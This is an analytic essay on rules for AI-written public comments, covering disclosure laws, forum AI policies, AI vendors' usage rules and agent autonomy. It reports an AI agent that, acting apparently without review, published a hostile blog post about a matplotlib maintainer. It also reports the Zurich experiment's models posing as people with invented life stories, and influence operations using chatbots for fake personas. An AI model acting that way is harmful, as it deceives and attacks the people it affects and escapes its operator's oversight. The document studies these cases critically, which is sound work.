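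Bot laws also have constitutional problems. When the bot is selling something, a court would probably apply the lenient test from *Zauderer*. The election part of California's law is more vulnerable, because judges protect political speech most strongly. *I Smell a Bot*, a law review comment, recommends that legislators avoid appearing to target political content and widen the commercial part of the law instead. A rule about bots that comment on regulations would face the same difficulty, although limiting it to operators who intend to deceive would make it easier to defend.

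### Proving that you are not a bot

Enforcing a bot disclosure law can hurt people the law was never meant to cover. In *Regulating Bot Speech*, Lamo and Calo (2019) worry about what happens after someone accuses an account of being a bot, though they acknowledge that requiring disclosure seems harmless at first because it doesn't censor what the bot says.

Suppose the resident posts anonymously about the wood stove rule because she works for a company that supports it. An opponent reports her account as an unlabelled bot, and an official asks her to prove that she is human. The obvious way is to say who she is, but then she would give up the anonymity that the Supreme Court protected for McIntyre, even though the bot law does not apply to her. Calo made this point about California's bill in Stanford CIS's *How Bots Could Hack Your Health*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had also objected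 in May 2018 that the bill would "unmask" the people who make bots, according to *Everything Is Not Terminator*, an article that defended a revised version of the bill.

Requiring officials to prove that an account is automated before they demand anything from its owner could avoid some of this. An account that posts every four seconds for a week is probably automated, and officials can see that without knowing who owns it. But an agent that posts twice a day looks much like a person who does the same. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* argues that imprecise labelling laws could silence the people they are meant to protect, partly because bots are hard to identify. A platform that had to act quickly on every accusation would probably remove some human accounts by mistake.

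A better answer to Lamo and Calo is a proof of personhood, a check that a human controls an account, ideally without revealing who. In one design, an office that already knows a resident's identity gives her a digital credential. When a website challenges her account, her phone uses the credential to produce a mathematical proof that someone on the office's list controls the account. The proof doesn't reveal her name to the website, and a well-designed system also prevents the office from finding out where she used the credential.

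American law has nothing quite like this, but the signed statements in *Buckley* show that the Court cares about when and to whom people must identify themselves. Keeping names from the public is not always enough to save a disclosure rule. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court struck down a rule that made charities report their major donors to California, even though the state had promised to keep the names confidential. A credential that gives the website no name should be easier to defend than either requirement. It would still burden people who have no identity documents or who do not trust the office that issues it.

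The European Commission also keeps identity out of the EU's hidden marks, saying they should record how a text was made but not who made it. Its guidance on agents is less protective, because an agent that names the person it is acting for would identify the resident in every message. An American law that copied this rule for political messages would conflict with *Talley*, but one that required only the word "automated" would not reveal her name.

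A proof of personhood also cannot show who decided on a post. The resident could pass the check in the morning and let her agent use the account for the rest of the day. The account would then be a bot under California's definition, even though it belongs to a real person.

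## Where do websites draw the line?

The First Amendment leaves private websites free to restrict AI writing. Suppose the resident has a program turn her three points about wood stoves into an online post, which she reads and approves before publishing. Hacker News forbids such a post. LessWrong would probably reject it if it were her first post there. Reddit has no general rule against it, although some of its communities do. The sites treat the post differently mainly because they check different things.

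### The wording

Since March 2026, the guidelines of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, have included the line "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments." The moderator who posts as dang had already written in 2025 that the site had never allowed generated comments, but he was reluctant to add a formal rule because the area was "pretty fuzzy" and users were handling the problem well.

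The second half is harder on honest writers, since it covers a resident who wrote the whole page herself and had a program fix the grammar. dang explained that the site included it to protect people like her. He had seen many users get angry replies after using ChatGPT to correct the English in a comment, and he did not want disabled users or people nervous about their English to suffer for trying to improve their writing. One second-language user likewise reported that colleagues and professors would tolerate errors but not AI text.

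This is an odd kind of protection, because it takes a tool away from the nervous writer instead of restricting the people who write the angry replies. It also does little for someone who can't easily write without software. One user who answered dang sometimes dictates comments when health problems flare up, and called this a slight exception to never pasting in a model's text. dang said moderators had to apply the rule with care, and that the site deliberately avoids making its rules precise. So a disabled user may get an exception, but can't know that in advance and might have to tell a stranger about their disability to get one.

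The same user argued, probably correctly, that moderators get a false impression of AI editing because they notice only the clumsy cases. In Saha and colleagues' test on peer reviews, the best detectors flagged only about 3 percent of the reviews that AI had merely polished. The rule therefore catches only a minority of the people who used AI lightly.

People caught by the rule often don't know they have broken it. In mid-2026 dang wrote that when he traced suspicious comments back to particular users, most had used something like a grammar checker. They didn't think of it as AI, he said, but it left patterns typical of a language model in their text. He called the site's methods imperfect but saw no alternative while it was receiving so many generated comments. His cases show that an honest user can break the rule by accepting a suggested rewording. They don't show that most flagged comments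 come from grammar checkers, because someone who posts hundreds of generated comments has little reason to discuss them with a moderator.

As of July 2026, the rule covered what people write on Hacker News but not the articles they link to. dang described readers as developing an allergy to prose that sounds like a language model and treating it as low-status once they notice it. A user replied that there was a more serious problem than status. When an AI-written document contains a mistake, a reader can't tell whether the author misunderstood the subject or failed to catch the program's error, and so doesn't know what to discuss. This is a better argument for the rule than dang's, but it applies most strongly to people who publish text they haven't absorbed. It applies less to the resident, who could answer any question about her stove.

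The English Wikipedia tightened its rule on AI text in March 2026. Editors may not use a language model to generate or rewrite article text, because the results often break the encyclopedia's requirements on sources and accuracy. They may use one to suggest basic corrections to their own writing if they check the changes and the model adds no new content. They may also use one to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia if they know both languages well enough to check the result.

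These exceptions make Wikipedia's rule easier on second-language editors than Hacker News's. Wikipedia also warns that some people naturally write like a language model, so style alone doesn't justify punishing an editor. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to quickly delete a page that has signs that nobody reviewed it, such as a chatbot's remarks to its user or citations of books that don't exist. This catches carelessness well, but misses fluent articles with real references that don't support their claims. Somebody has to read the references to find those.

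### The account

Reddit hosts thousands of volunteer-moderated forums called subreddits. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, set out new rules in *Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)* (March 25, 2026). Accounts that use automation in permitted ways carry an "[App]" label. Reddit removes harmful bots, at an average of 100,000 accounts a day. If an unlabeled account looks automated, Reddit may ask for confirmation that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if this can't be confirmed.

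In his post, Huffman called the use of AI to write a grey area. He said such writing could "feel off", but Reddit would not act against it sitewide for now. Its priority was to ensure there was "a real, live human behind the accounts". Individual subreddits could set stricter standards. Search Engine Journal quotes Huffman saying that "the writing sucks" when people have AI compose their posts, and he wants users and subreddits to reject it.

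The resident's post would therefore comply with Reddit's rules but might still break those of the subreddit where she posted it. *AI Rules?*, a study of data from 2024, found that subreddit rules about AI were most common in communities about art and celebrities.

Reddit's human check is a practical form of proof of personhood. The lightest method is a passkey, a digital key stored on a device that the owner typically unlocks with a face, a fingerprint or a code. It requires no identity document, but Huffman wrote that it shows only that "a human probably did something". One person could pass the check for many accounts. According to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*, Reddit started with passkeys and Face ID.

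Reddit is also considering World ID, best known for the Orb, a device that scans people's eyes. Unlike passkeys, such services could stop one person from posing as 500 neighbours. But they require more trust, especially from people asked to give a company a biometric scan before they can post. Huffman ranked checks of government documents last for security and privacy, and said Reddit uses them only where a country such as Britain or Australia requires it. He promised that, whatever the method, Reddit would not learn the user's real identity and the outside service would not learn the username.

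These checks can stop an operator from running thousands of unattended accounts, but they don't stop a person from pasting generated comments into one account all day. Meanwhile, a volunteer moderator who runs a script for repetitive tasks could receive the "[App]" label despite writing every comment by hand, as PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) points out. Keeping separate accounts for automation and personal use solves this problem for people who know to do it, and Reddit encourages the practice, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

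Reddit also wants to treat users' remarks as reports, including insults that call someone a bot. PPC Land notes that people could use this to force checks on accounts whose opinions they dislike. Mistaken accusations are also easy to make without malice. In WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, Jenny Campbell remembers first being accused after she answered a serious question about mental health in a careful, professional tone.

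On Reddit, Campbell could clear herself by unlocking her phone. On Hacker News she would have to persuade a moderator that she had chosen her own words, which is much harder to prove. Reddit's account check is easier on people who write formally, in a second language or with software, as long as it works and someone hears appeals. One Reddit user said she lost her Instagram account after being mistaken for a bot, and did not get it back even after sending videos of herself.

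### The person's responsibility

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, tried in 2025 to judge posts by what the author had done with the text. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* let established users write with AI if they added "significant value" beyond what the AI produced and vouched for everything in the result. They had to leave out anything they couldn't verify or didn't understand. As a rough guide, they were expected to spend at least one minute on every 50 words.

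This comes close to requiring adoption, but moderators can't verify six minutes of reading. The policy also told authors to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant, which moderators could detect. In March 2026, the site's staff acknowledged in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* that the style requirement had made the policy a ban in practice. They had enforced it fairly consistently against new users and "very inconsistently" against existing ones.

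The revised policy moved back towards regulating wording. Authors must now put AI text in a separate block that names the model. This includes human writing that a model has substantially edited and AI writing that a person has revised. Lightly edited human text needs no label, nor does text that takes facts or arguments from research with AI, as long as the author wrote the sentences. Software rejects posts if the text outside the labelled blocks scores too high on an AI detector.

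The staff's reason was that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author thinks. A reader who asks why the author is so confident of a claim gains little from hearing that a program wrote the sentence and the author doesn't really believe it. The staff added that AI editing often changes a text's meaning without the author noticing.

The researcher Neel Nanda objected that he would have to label several of his most popular posts. He dictates a rough draft, has Gemini write it up in his style and edits the result. He suggested letting authors declare that they stood by a post as fully as if they had written it themselves. A moderator replied that this was roughly the right standard, but he had been surprised by how badly people judged whether they met it. The moderators still decided that Nanda's posts were fine, partly because they did not read like AI writing and had scored zero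 on the detector. Writers with more heavily edited work could ask permission to omit the label.

Another author in the discussion used Claude to clean up dictated drafts for two-thirds of a long series and saw nothing wrong with them. The author later found the drafts almost useless to other readers and rewrote nearly every sentence. The author mostly blamed the dictation, so the story is not evidence that Claude distorted anything, but it does show how easily people approve a text because they already know what they meant.

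The arrangement favours people the moderators know. Nanda could negotiate, but a later version of *New LessWrong Editor!* says that first-time users face something closer to a complete ban. The resident would be a first-time user. In *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, a question posted on the site, a second-language writer explained that he drafted his own posts and used a model only to make the English clear. The revised policy allows this if the edits are light. For people who aren't fluent, the site recommends writing in their own language and asking for a direct translation without any rewriting. That is good advice for someone who writes well in Polish, but less useful to someone who struggles to write in any language.

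A related forum for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, chose the option its *EA Forum LLM-use policy* calls "liberal". Writers must disclose their use of AI, the forum makes low-quality posts less visible, and readers decide what to read. This burdens honest writers less than rejecting their posts would, but a label can still put readers off, and writers who hide their use of AI gain an advantage if nobody notices.

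arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, holds authors responsible without objecting to AI writing as such. Authors must report any significant use of a language model, and everyone who signs a paper answers for all of it, however they produced the text. In July 2026 arXiv clarified the penalty. Authors who submit unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026), but only on "incontrovertible evidence" such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover note telling the author to fill in the real numbers.

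A court treats a lawyer who files invented cases in much the same way. The rule lets a careful scientist writing in a second language use as much help as she needs, which matters because arXiv also requires an English version of every new paper. But it applies only to errors that prove nobody checked. A plausible false result can get through, and so can a paper whose author deleted the leftover note and read nothing else.

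### The quantity

arXiv left the wording alone, but it still had too many papers. On October 1, 2026, it limited each submitter to two new papers a calendar month, with no more than three active submissions at once. Boboris (2026) explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that people used to face a practical limit on how fast they could write independent papers, and volunteer moderators restrained the few who went well beyond it. AI had removed that limit. The cap was a stopgap while arXiv improved its moderation.

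| Month | Papers submitted to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, under the cap | About 42,000 |

The October figure comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). It is about 4 percent above September's, but one month can't show that the cap failed, since the total might have risen further without it. The cap was unlikely to reduce the total by much if most submitters send only one or two papers a month. For example, 21,000 people sending two papers each would submit 42,000.

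The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to everyone who wrote it. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting, which a scientist who works alone can't do.

The rule ignores how people write, so it doesn't affect the resident at all, and it treats a second-language author with heavy AI help the same as anyone else. It mainly burdens people who produce a lot of good work quickly. Avasthi (2026) argues that arXiv is letting its volunteers' time determine how much science enters the record, when researchers with AI and automated laboratories can get from a question to a result in days. She also objects that rejected papers count towards the limit. An author whose paper arXiv rejects for unclear English would lose half the month's allowance, which is another reason to let AI correct the English first.

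Avasthi's essay is a good example of assisted writing. She disclosed that she had told Claude her complaints, had it organise them into a post, and then argued with it and revised the draft wherever she disagreed. Her readers therefore know whose complaints they are and how she produced the text. Hacker News would still not accept the text as a comment, and LessWrong would probably require a labelled block.

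Her main objection has less force for a site that depends on volunteers. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators, which would take time to handle even if every paper were excellent. A cap on submissions is a reasonable way to ration that time, but it doesn't identify which papers deserve it.

### The Zurich experiment

In April 2025, the moderators of the subreddit r/changemyview revealed an experiment that would have passed some of these tests and failed others. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on the subreddit and posted them from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users. The other users did not know they were part of a study.

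The researchers compared three ways of writing the comments. In the first, a language model received only the post it was answering. In the second, it also received a guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from the poster's earlier posts. In the third, they used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas.

| Who or what wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
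|---|---|
| Model that saw only the post | 17% |
| Model with guesses about the poster | 18% |
| Model trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary users | About 3% |

The AI comments succeeded three to six times as often as people's. Profiling the poster made almost no difference. The researchers also reported that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI was writing the comments.

But the models were allowed to make up personal experiences. Their comments included invented first-person accounts from a man who had survived statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the idea that a bot's invented anecdote might have influenced his opinion "abhorrent". He later pointed out that the invention also undermined the comparison with human commenters. The experiment may show that debaters who make up experiences,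 whether human or machine, beat those who stick to the truth. The human figure also mixes hurried comments with careful ones, so it is a low standard for a program set up to persuade in every comment.

A university ethics committee had reviewed the project in 2024 and given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers apologised for breaking the subreddit's rule against undisclosed AI comments but argued that the subject's importance justified doing so. The moderators filed a complaint, and Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish the results formally. Soon afterwards, Huffman announced that Reddit would need to know whether its users were human (*Reddit will tighten verification to keep out human-like AI bots*).

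The researchers defended themselves partly by saying that one of them had checked every comment for harm before it went out. So a person had read and approved each text, as the resident does with her letter. The table applies the websites' later tests to the experiment.

| Test | Would the Zurich comments pass? |
|---|---|
| Hacker News's ban on AI wording | No, though the software and readers might not notice |
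| Reddit's check for a human behind the account | Perhaps, because a researcher could unlock a passkey for each account |
| LessWrong's 2025 duty to vouch for the contents | No, because nobody could vouch for an invented life |
| A cap of two comments a month, like arXiv's | Only if the researchers had used more than 170 accounts over the five months |

The cap would also ruin a discussion forum, where regular users write far more than two comments a month. The duty to vouch addresses the actual wrong most precisely. A researcher could honestly say that a comment was safe to post, but not "this happened to me". Someone who approves a text for release commits to less than someone who adopts it as their own. The resident can adopt the comment because the stove and the power cuts are real.

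Even so, a duty that applies only to AI writing would leave a gap. If the researchers had typed the same stories themselves, their comments would have followed Hacker News's rule on wording and passed Reddit's check for a human, but the people who changed their minds would still have been persuaded by an invented man.

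## Where do AI assistants draw the line for the people who use them?

Companies that run AI assistants can refuse to write a text, while websites and agencies deal with it after it has been written. As of December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all appear to allow the resident's request for a letter about her wood stove, and all three forbid an organiser to send letters in the names of people who never agreed. They differ on whether an organiser may send letters for supporters who did agree, and none has a rule specifically for an agent that files public comments by itself.

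The companies control their assistants through two kinds of document. Usage policies set terms for customers, who can lose their accounts for breaking them. The other kind describes how the model should behave in a conversation. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which it called its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anthropic has a constitution, whose principles it trains Claude to follow.

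### What the companies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban spam, impersonation, political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains that campaigning covers producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. Customers may use ChatGPT to help draft a speech that a person will deliver, but not to write campaign messages tailored to individual voters, "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". OpenAI says these limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI.

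OpenAI does not define lobbying, which matters more for public comments. In everyday English, anyone who urges officials to change a rule is lobbying them, as the resident is doing. The federal lobbying law would exempt her comment, but OpenAI has not said whether its rule follows that law. It probably does not mean to stop her, since the help page supports "responsible use of AI for civic and campaign work".

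In June 2024, Anthropic prohibited using its AI for lobbying to influence "regulatory agencies on legislative, regulatory, or policy matters", including direct communication with officials. It announced the end of this ban in *Usage policy update* (2025), after users complained that the ban got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing.

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, and concentrates on deception. Customers may not impersonate real people to mislead anyone about how widely a view is held. They also may not hide who sponsors a message meant to influence officials, or send officials mass automated messages that hide their artificial origin. Anthropic wrote in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) that it had gathered scattered rules into a new section on deceptive campaigns after state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial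 firms used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. According to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026), the same revision lifted a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting. The ban on hidden sponsors is stricter than the law that applied to the broadband industry's net neutrality campaign.

Google's much shorter *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids spam, impersonating someone to deceive, and helping to spread deceptive claims about governmental or democratic processes. It has no rule on campaigning or lobbying.

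The companies also differ on whether an AI system has to identify itself. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots, and agents that communicate directly with outside users, to disclose that they are AI. OpenAI's usage policies have no separate rule on this, but their bans on deceit and impersonation would cover an automated account posing as a neighbour. Google forbids customers to deceive people by claiming that generated content "was created solely by a human".

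None of this clearly obliges the resident to add a note to her letter. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Privacy and Identity Rights Violations* preserves an older Anthropic clause against "presenting results as human-generated", which could have covered any unlabelled letter. Anthropic has since removed that phrase but still forbids submitting "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". What is proper presumably depends on who receives the work. No federal rule requires commenters to credit their software, but Hacker News bans AI-edited comments, so someone who has Claude polish a comment there may be breaking Anthropic's rules as well as the site's.

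The documents on model behaviour are more general. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised not to allow "targeted or scaled" manipulation or uses that erode participation in civic processes. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that the February 2025 version included a rule against facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views". Making the resident's honest case as strongly as possible is hard to describe as manipulation. The promise about participation could support arguments for or against refusal, because 20,000 invented letters can bury real comments, but an assistant that refuses to help the resident may keep her out of the process entirely.

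Even-handedness is the principle in Claude's constitution most relevant to her request. Anthropic reported in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. Claude should therefore help a neighbour who supports the wood stove rule just as well as it helps her.

### Three requests

The table applies the usage policies to three requests: "draft my comment on this rule", "write 500 versions for the names on this list" and "watch for new proposals and file comments for me". Answers marked "Stated" come directly from the company's wording, and the others are inferences.

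| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft my comment | Probably allowed, though "lobbying" is undefined (inferred) | Allowed, since the lobbying ban ended (inferred) | Allowed (inferred) |
| Write 500 versions, for people who have not agreed | Forbidden (stated) | Forbidden (stated) | Forbidden (stated) |
| Write 500 versions, for people who have all agreed | Probably forbidden as lobbying (inferred) | Allowed if the organiser hides neither the sponsor nor the use of AI (inferred) | Probably allowed (inferred) |
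| Watch for proposals and file | Unclear | Probably allowed if the agent identifies itself (inferred) | Probably allowed if nobody is deceived (inferred) |

For the first request, no company requires the resident to read her letter before she sends it. The companies' rules cover deception and scale, and she decides whether to adopt the words as her own.

The answer to the second request can depend on its subject. OpenAI's help page would forbid the 500 letters if they supported a ballot measure on wood stoves, even if every supporter had agreed and a human had checked each one. A proposed EPA rule involves no candidate, party or ballot measure, so OpenAI would have to rely on its ban on lobbying or on spam to forbid the letters.

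Under Anthropic's rules, how the messages are sent also matters. When the organiser gives each supporter a draft to edit and send, the supporters are writing to the EPA with help. But if the organiser's software sends all 500 messages without mentioning AI, they look like the automated messages to officials that Anthropic forbids.

For the third request, OpenAI requires human review before anyone automates "high-stakes" actions, including submissions, in areas such as law, migration and essential government services. The rule applies only to submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety or other important interests. It would cover an asylum application but probably not a comment on wood stoves, since no decision about the resident's own case depends on the comment.

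Anthropic holds customers responsible for what their agents do through browsers and other tools. It also forbids getting around another service's guardrails, so an agent that solved the reCAPTCHA test on Regulations.gov would probably break that rule. These terms bind only Anthropic's customers and don't settle who is legally responsible for the filing.

### What a conversation leaves out

Suppose the organiser pastes 500 names and addresses into a chat. The people may have signed up at a meeting, or the organiser may have copied them from a directory, as the utility's representative did in Warren in 1935. Both lists would look the same, and although the assistant can ask where the names came from, it can't check the answer.

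The organiser can also leave out the names. They can ask for a letter from a 63-year-old woman who heats with wood in one chat, and for one from a retired logger on a steep road in the next. Each request looks just like the resident's. The company can compare requests across an account, but the model answering a single chat normally cannot. Anthropic also forbids spreading prohibited work over several accounts. But if an organiser divides the job between three companies, or runs an openly available model on their own computer, no company can see the whole campaign.

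A limit on volume would stop some organisers who invent commenters, but it would also stop some honest services. A website that helps visitors comment on regulations may send all their requests to a model through one business account. The model's developer could then find it hard to tell a thousand real residents from one organiser who made them up.

A rule strict enough to stop every organiser with a list of names would also stop advocacy groups from getting help with their members' letters. For example, an asthma charity might have 500 members each fill in a form about smoke on their street, then ask an AI assistant to turn the answers into readable letters. If the assistant refused, the members could still sign a joint letter, but they would lose help with presenting their own evidence, which is the most useful thing they can offer the EPA.

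An assistant can't tell from a chat whether people have consented, but it can often tell when it is being asked to invent facts about them. The charity supplies 500 sets of facts, whereas an organiser who supplies only names and asks for a different hardship for each household is openly asking for false evidence. An assistant can refuse that request without knowing anything about the list, and the refusal wouldn't hinder the charity. The organiser could make up the hardships elsewhere and paste them in, so refusing would stop only careless or lazy organisers, though a labour-saving tool probably attracts many of them.

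In April 2026, Anthropic published results from a test of how well Claude tells acceptable election requests from harmful ones. The test used 300 harmful prompts, such as requests for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 handled all 600 appropriately, and Sonnet 4.6 made about one mistake. In longer simulated conversations that followed the steps of an influence operation (a coordinated effort to manipulate opinion with fake personas or content), Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90 percent of the time.

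The lower scores are probably the better guide to how the models would respond to a determined organiser, who can keep trying after a refusal. Anthropic has released newer models since then. A test that labels each prompt harmful or legitimate also can't measure the organiser's case, because whether the same prompt is harmful depends on whether the people agreed.

### Who the companies have caught

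OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned. Many of OpenAI's cases involve social media comments. According to WKAR (2024), OpenAI said in May 2024 that an Israeli operation run by the firm Stoic had used its models to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X and to invent biographies for fake accounts. That October, OpenAI (2024) described a network that wrote comments for X and Facebook. Many of the comments praised Azerbaijan, but the range of other subjects suggested that someone might be selling comments as a service.

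The June 2025 report included a Philippine marketing firm that mass-produced political comments, which makes it one of the published cases closest to the organiser with a list. A Chinese operation in the same report is probably the clearest example of staged debate. Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes how the operation used ChatGPT to write comments in English, Chinese and Urdu. The operators often generated both a post and the replies to it, and their posts took both sides on the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development.

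More recent operations have joined real policy disputes. In June 2026, OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* that it had banned accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely make the same complaint, so readers can tell little from the wording of such a comment about who is behind it. OpenAI objected to the covert operation behind the comments.

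These campaigns have mostly reached few people. In October 2026, OpenAI described an Iranian operation whose batches of comments in English and Persian drew few likes, views or replies, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The same people did better with seven fake journalists, who placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The articles reached readers because they ran in real publications that already had an audience. Ben Nimmo, an OpenAI investigator, had told reporters in 2024 that AI could increase the volume of content but did not solve the problem of distribution.

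That is reassuring about social media but much less reassuring about public comments. A fake post works only if people notice it, but an agency has to consider any relevant comment it receives, even if the public never notices it. The emails at South Coast went directly to the people who were about to vote.

The reports are also a poor guide to how common the practice is. A company can report only the operations it finds, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents its cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than as typical misuse.

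Investigators have found these operations partly through evidence outside the chats. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake think tank with copied academic work and an index that flattered Russia. In the Iranian case, the users wrote mostly in Persian and connected through VPNs, services that disguise a computer's location. Anthropic has software that flags possible violations and a team that investigates coordinated abuse. An American consultant who writes in English from an office in Sacramento would show none of these signs of a foreign operation and might look like any other busy customer.

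### Should companies refuse political drafting at all?

The best argument for refusing is that the AI company may be the only one able to see that the letters share a source. An agency receives 500 letters from 500 names, but if the organiser was careless, the company can see that one customer asked for all of them. It can stop the job before anyone has to read the letters, and the organiser can still write them by hand.

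OpenAI has tried broad restrictions since before ChatGPT existed. In February 2021 it told developers that they could not build generators for tweets or Instagram posts. By 2023 it had banned campaigning and lobbying, except by grassroots advocacy organisations. The current policy does not include that exception. Futurism's *This is what it took?* reported in 2023 that OpenAI was developing software to flag political use.

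The broad bans were easy to break. The Washington Post got ChatGPT to produce material that violated them, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. The Mozilla Foundation made personalised campaign advertisements with an ordinary subscription in about five minutes. Today's safeguards may well be better, but those old experiments still show how a ban that a company can't enforce puts honest groups that read the terms at a disadvantage, since they will obey it and their less scrupulous opponents won't.

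When an assistant declines to write the resident's comment, the EPA also never learns that she had anything to report, whereas if an agency wrongly removes her comment, she can complain and a court may eventually ask why. OpenAI and Google let customers appeal against account restrictions, but someone with a 30-day comment deadline and one refused request is more likely to give up, while a lobbying firm would switch to another model or give the work to its staff.

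Undefined terms make this worse because the company decides what they mean. OpenAI can also exempt particular partners from some of its restrictions case by case. It gives national security as an example and might never grant an exemption for lobbying, but any system of private exceptions favours organisations large enough to ask for one.

People disagree with AI companies more about political speech than about most other things assistants do. When OpenAI compared the public's preferences with rankings based on its Model Spec, the two matched about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements clustered around subjects such as political content, sexual material and criticism of conspiracy theories. A company therefore can't assume that most people would draw the line where it does, though this doesn't show that the public wants fewer refusals.

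Anthropic's 2025 policy change, which ended its lobbying ban, is the closest thing to a test of a narrower rule. Anthropic has since reported propaganda offices and commercial firms using Claude for influence operations, but the deception in those cases was forbidden before and after the change, so they don't show that ending the ban caused any harm. No one has published a count of abuse before and after. On the present evidence, Anthropic's approach is easier to defend than OpenAI's. A company has good reason to refuse forged names, invented hardships and hidden sponsors, but much less reason to refuse advocacy because there is a lot of it, when the agency can group the letters and write to the people named on them.

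Even the narrower approach requires companies to watch what their customers write about politics. Anthropic says it shares intelligence about the operations it disrupts with authorities where appropriate. Few people will mind this when the customer is a foreign propaganda office. But if companies also reported suspicious public comments, they would be telling the government which citizens had drafted objections to its rules, possibly including some who decided not to send them.

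## Who is speaking when an AI agent posts on its own?

An agent is autonomous if nobody approves each of its actions, but the person who set it up may still have decided nearly everything it posts. Suppose the resident has an agent that can file comments for her. The table shows how much she leaves for the agent to decide under different instructions.

| What she decides | Her instruction | What she leaves to the agent |
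|---|---|---|
| The message | "File this letter, which I've read, on the day comments open" | Only the sending |
| Only the position | "Object to every new environmental proposal" | The reasons and the words |
| Only a goal | "Keep my heating costs down" | Whether to comment, which side to take and what to write |
| Nothing about speaking | "Sort my fuel bills into folders" | Everything, if the agent files a comment at all |

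She has adopted the comment only in the first row, because she read it before it was sent. If she decides only the position, she has given a general opinion in advance, which she may not hold about a specific proposal. For example, if the EPA offered grants for replacing old stoves, her agent would object even though she'd be glad to have the money. If she sets only a goal, the agent might support or oppose the grants, so even the position isn't hers. In the last row, her only connection to the comment is that she runs the software.

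She therefore stops adopting the agent's words as her own when she stops reading them, well before the agent starts choosing its own subjects. She can adopt them again at any level of autonomy. Even if she gave the agent only a goal, it could show her its draft, and if she read it and agreed, the comment would be as much hers as the letter written from three points. Her original instruction alone doesn't show whether the comment is her statement.

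### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, crabby-rathbun, an account on the code-sharing website GitHub, offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a volunteer-run software library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, closed the request. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explained that matplotlib required a human to be involved in new code, and that he had written up this task as practice for beginners.

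The account, which also used the name MJ Rathbun, belonged to an agent running on OpenClaw. People can install this program on their own computers to keep an agent working day and night. Each OpenClaw agent has a file called SOUL.md that describes its personality. Both the operator and the agent can edit the file.

After six days the operator came forward anonymously. The AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces the operator's account along with Shambaugh's analysis. The operator called the agent a social experiment. The agent had instructions to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When it reported that someone had commented on a contribution, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator wrote, "I did not review the blog post prior to it posting".

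If this is true, the operator set a goal and decided that the agent should write in public, but did not choose Shambaugh as a subject or decide what to say about him. This case is closest to the third row of the table.

The evidence for the operator's account is decent but incomplete. Shambaugh plotted the agent's activity on GitHub and found that it worked for 59 hours without a break and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. It also researched him and wrote a post of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have. This is strong evidence that software wrote the post but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for it, because a one-line order from the operator would have left the same public record.

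Shambaugh had no logs from the operator's computer. He estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator had ordered or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a person had pretended to be an agent. The operator had an obvious reason to play down their part. They wrote in their statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the context suggests that they left out a "not".

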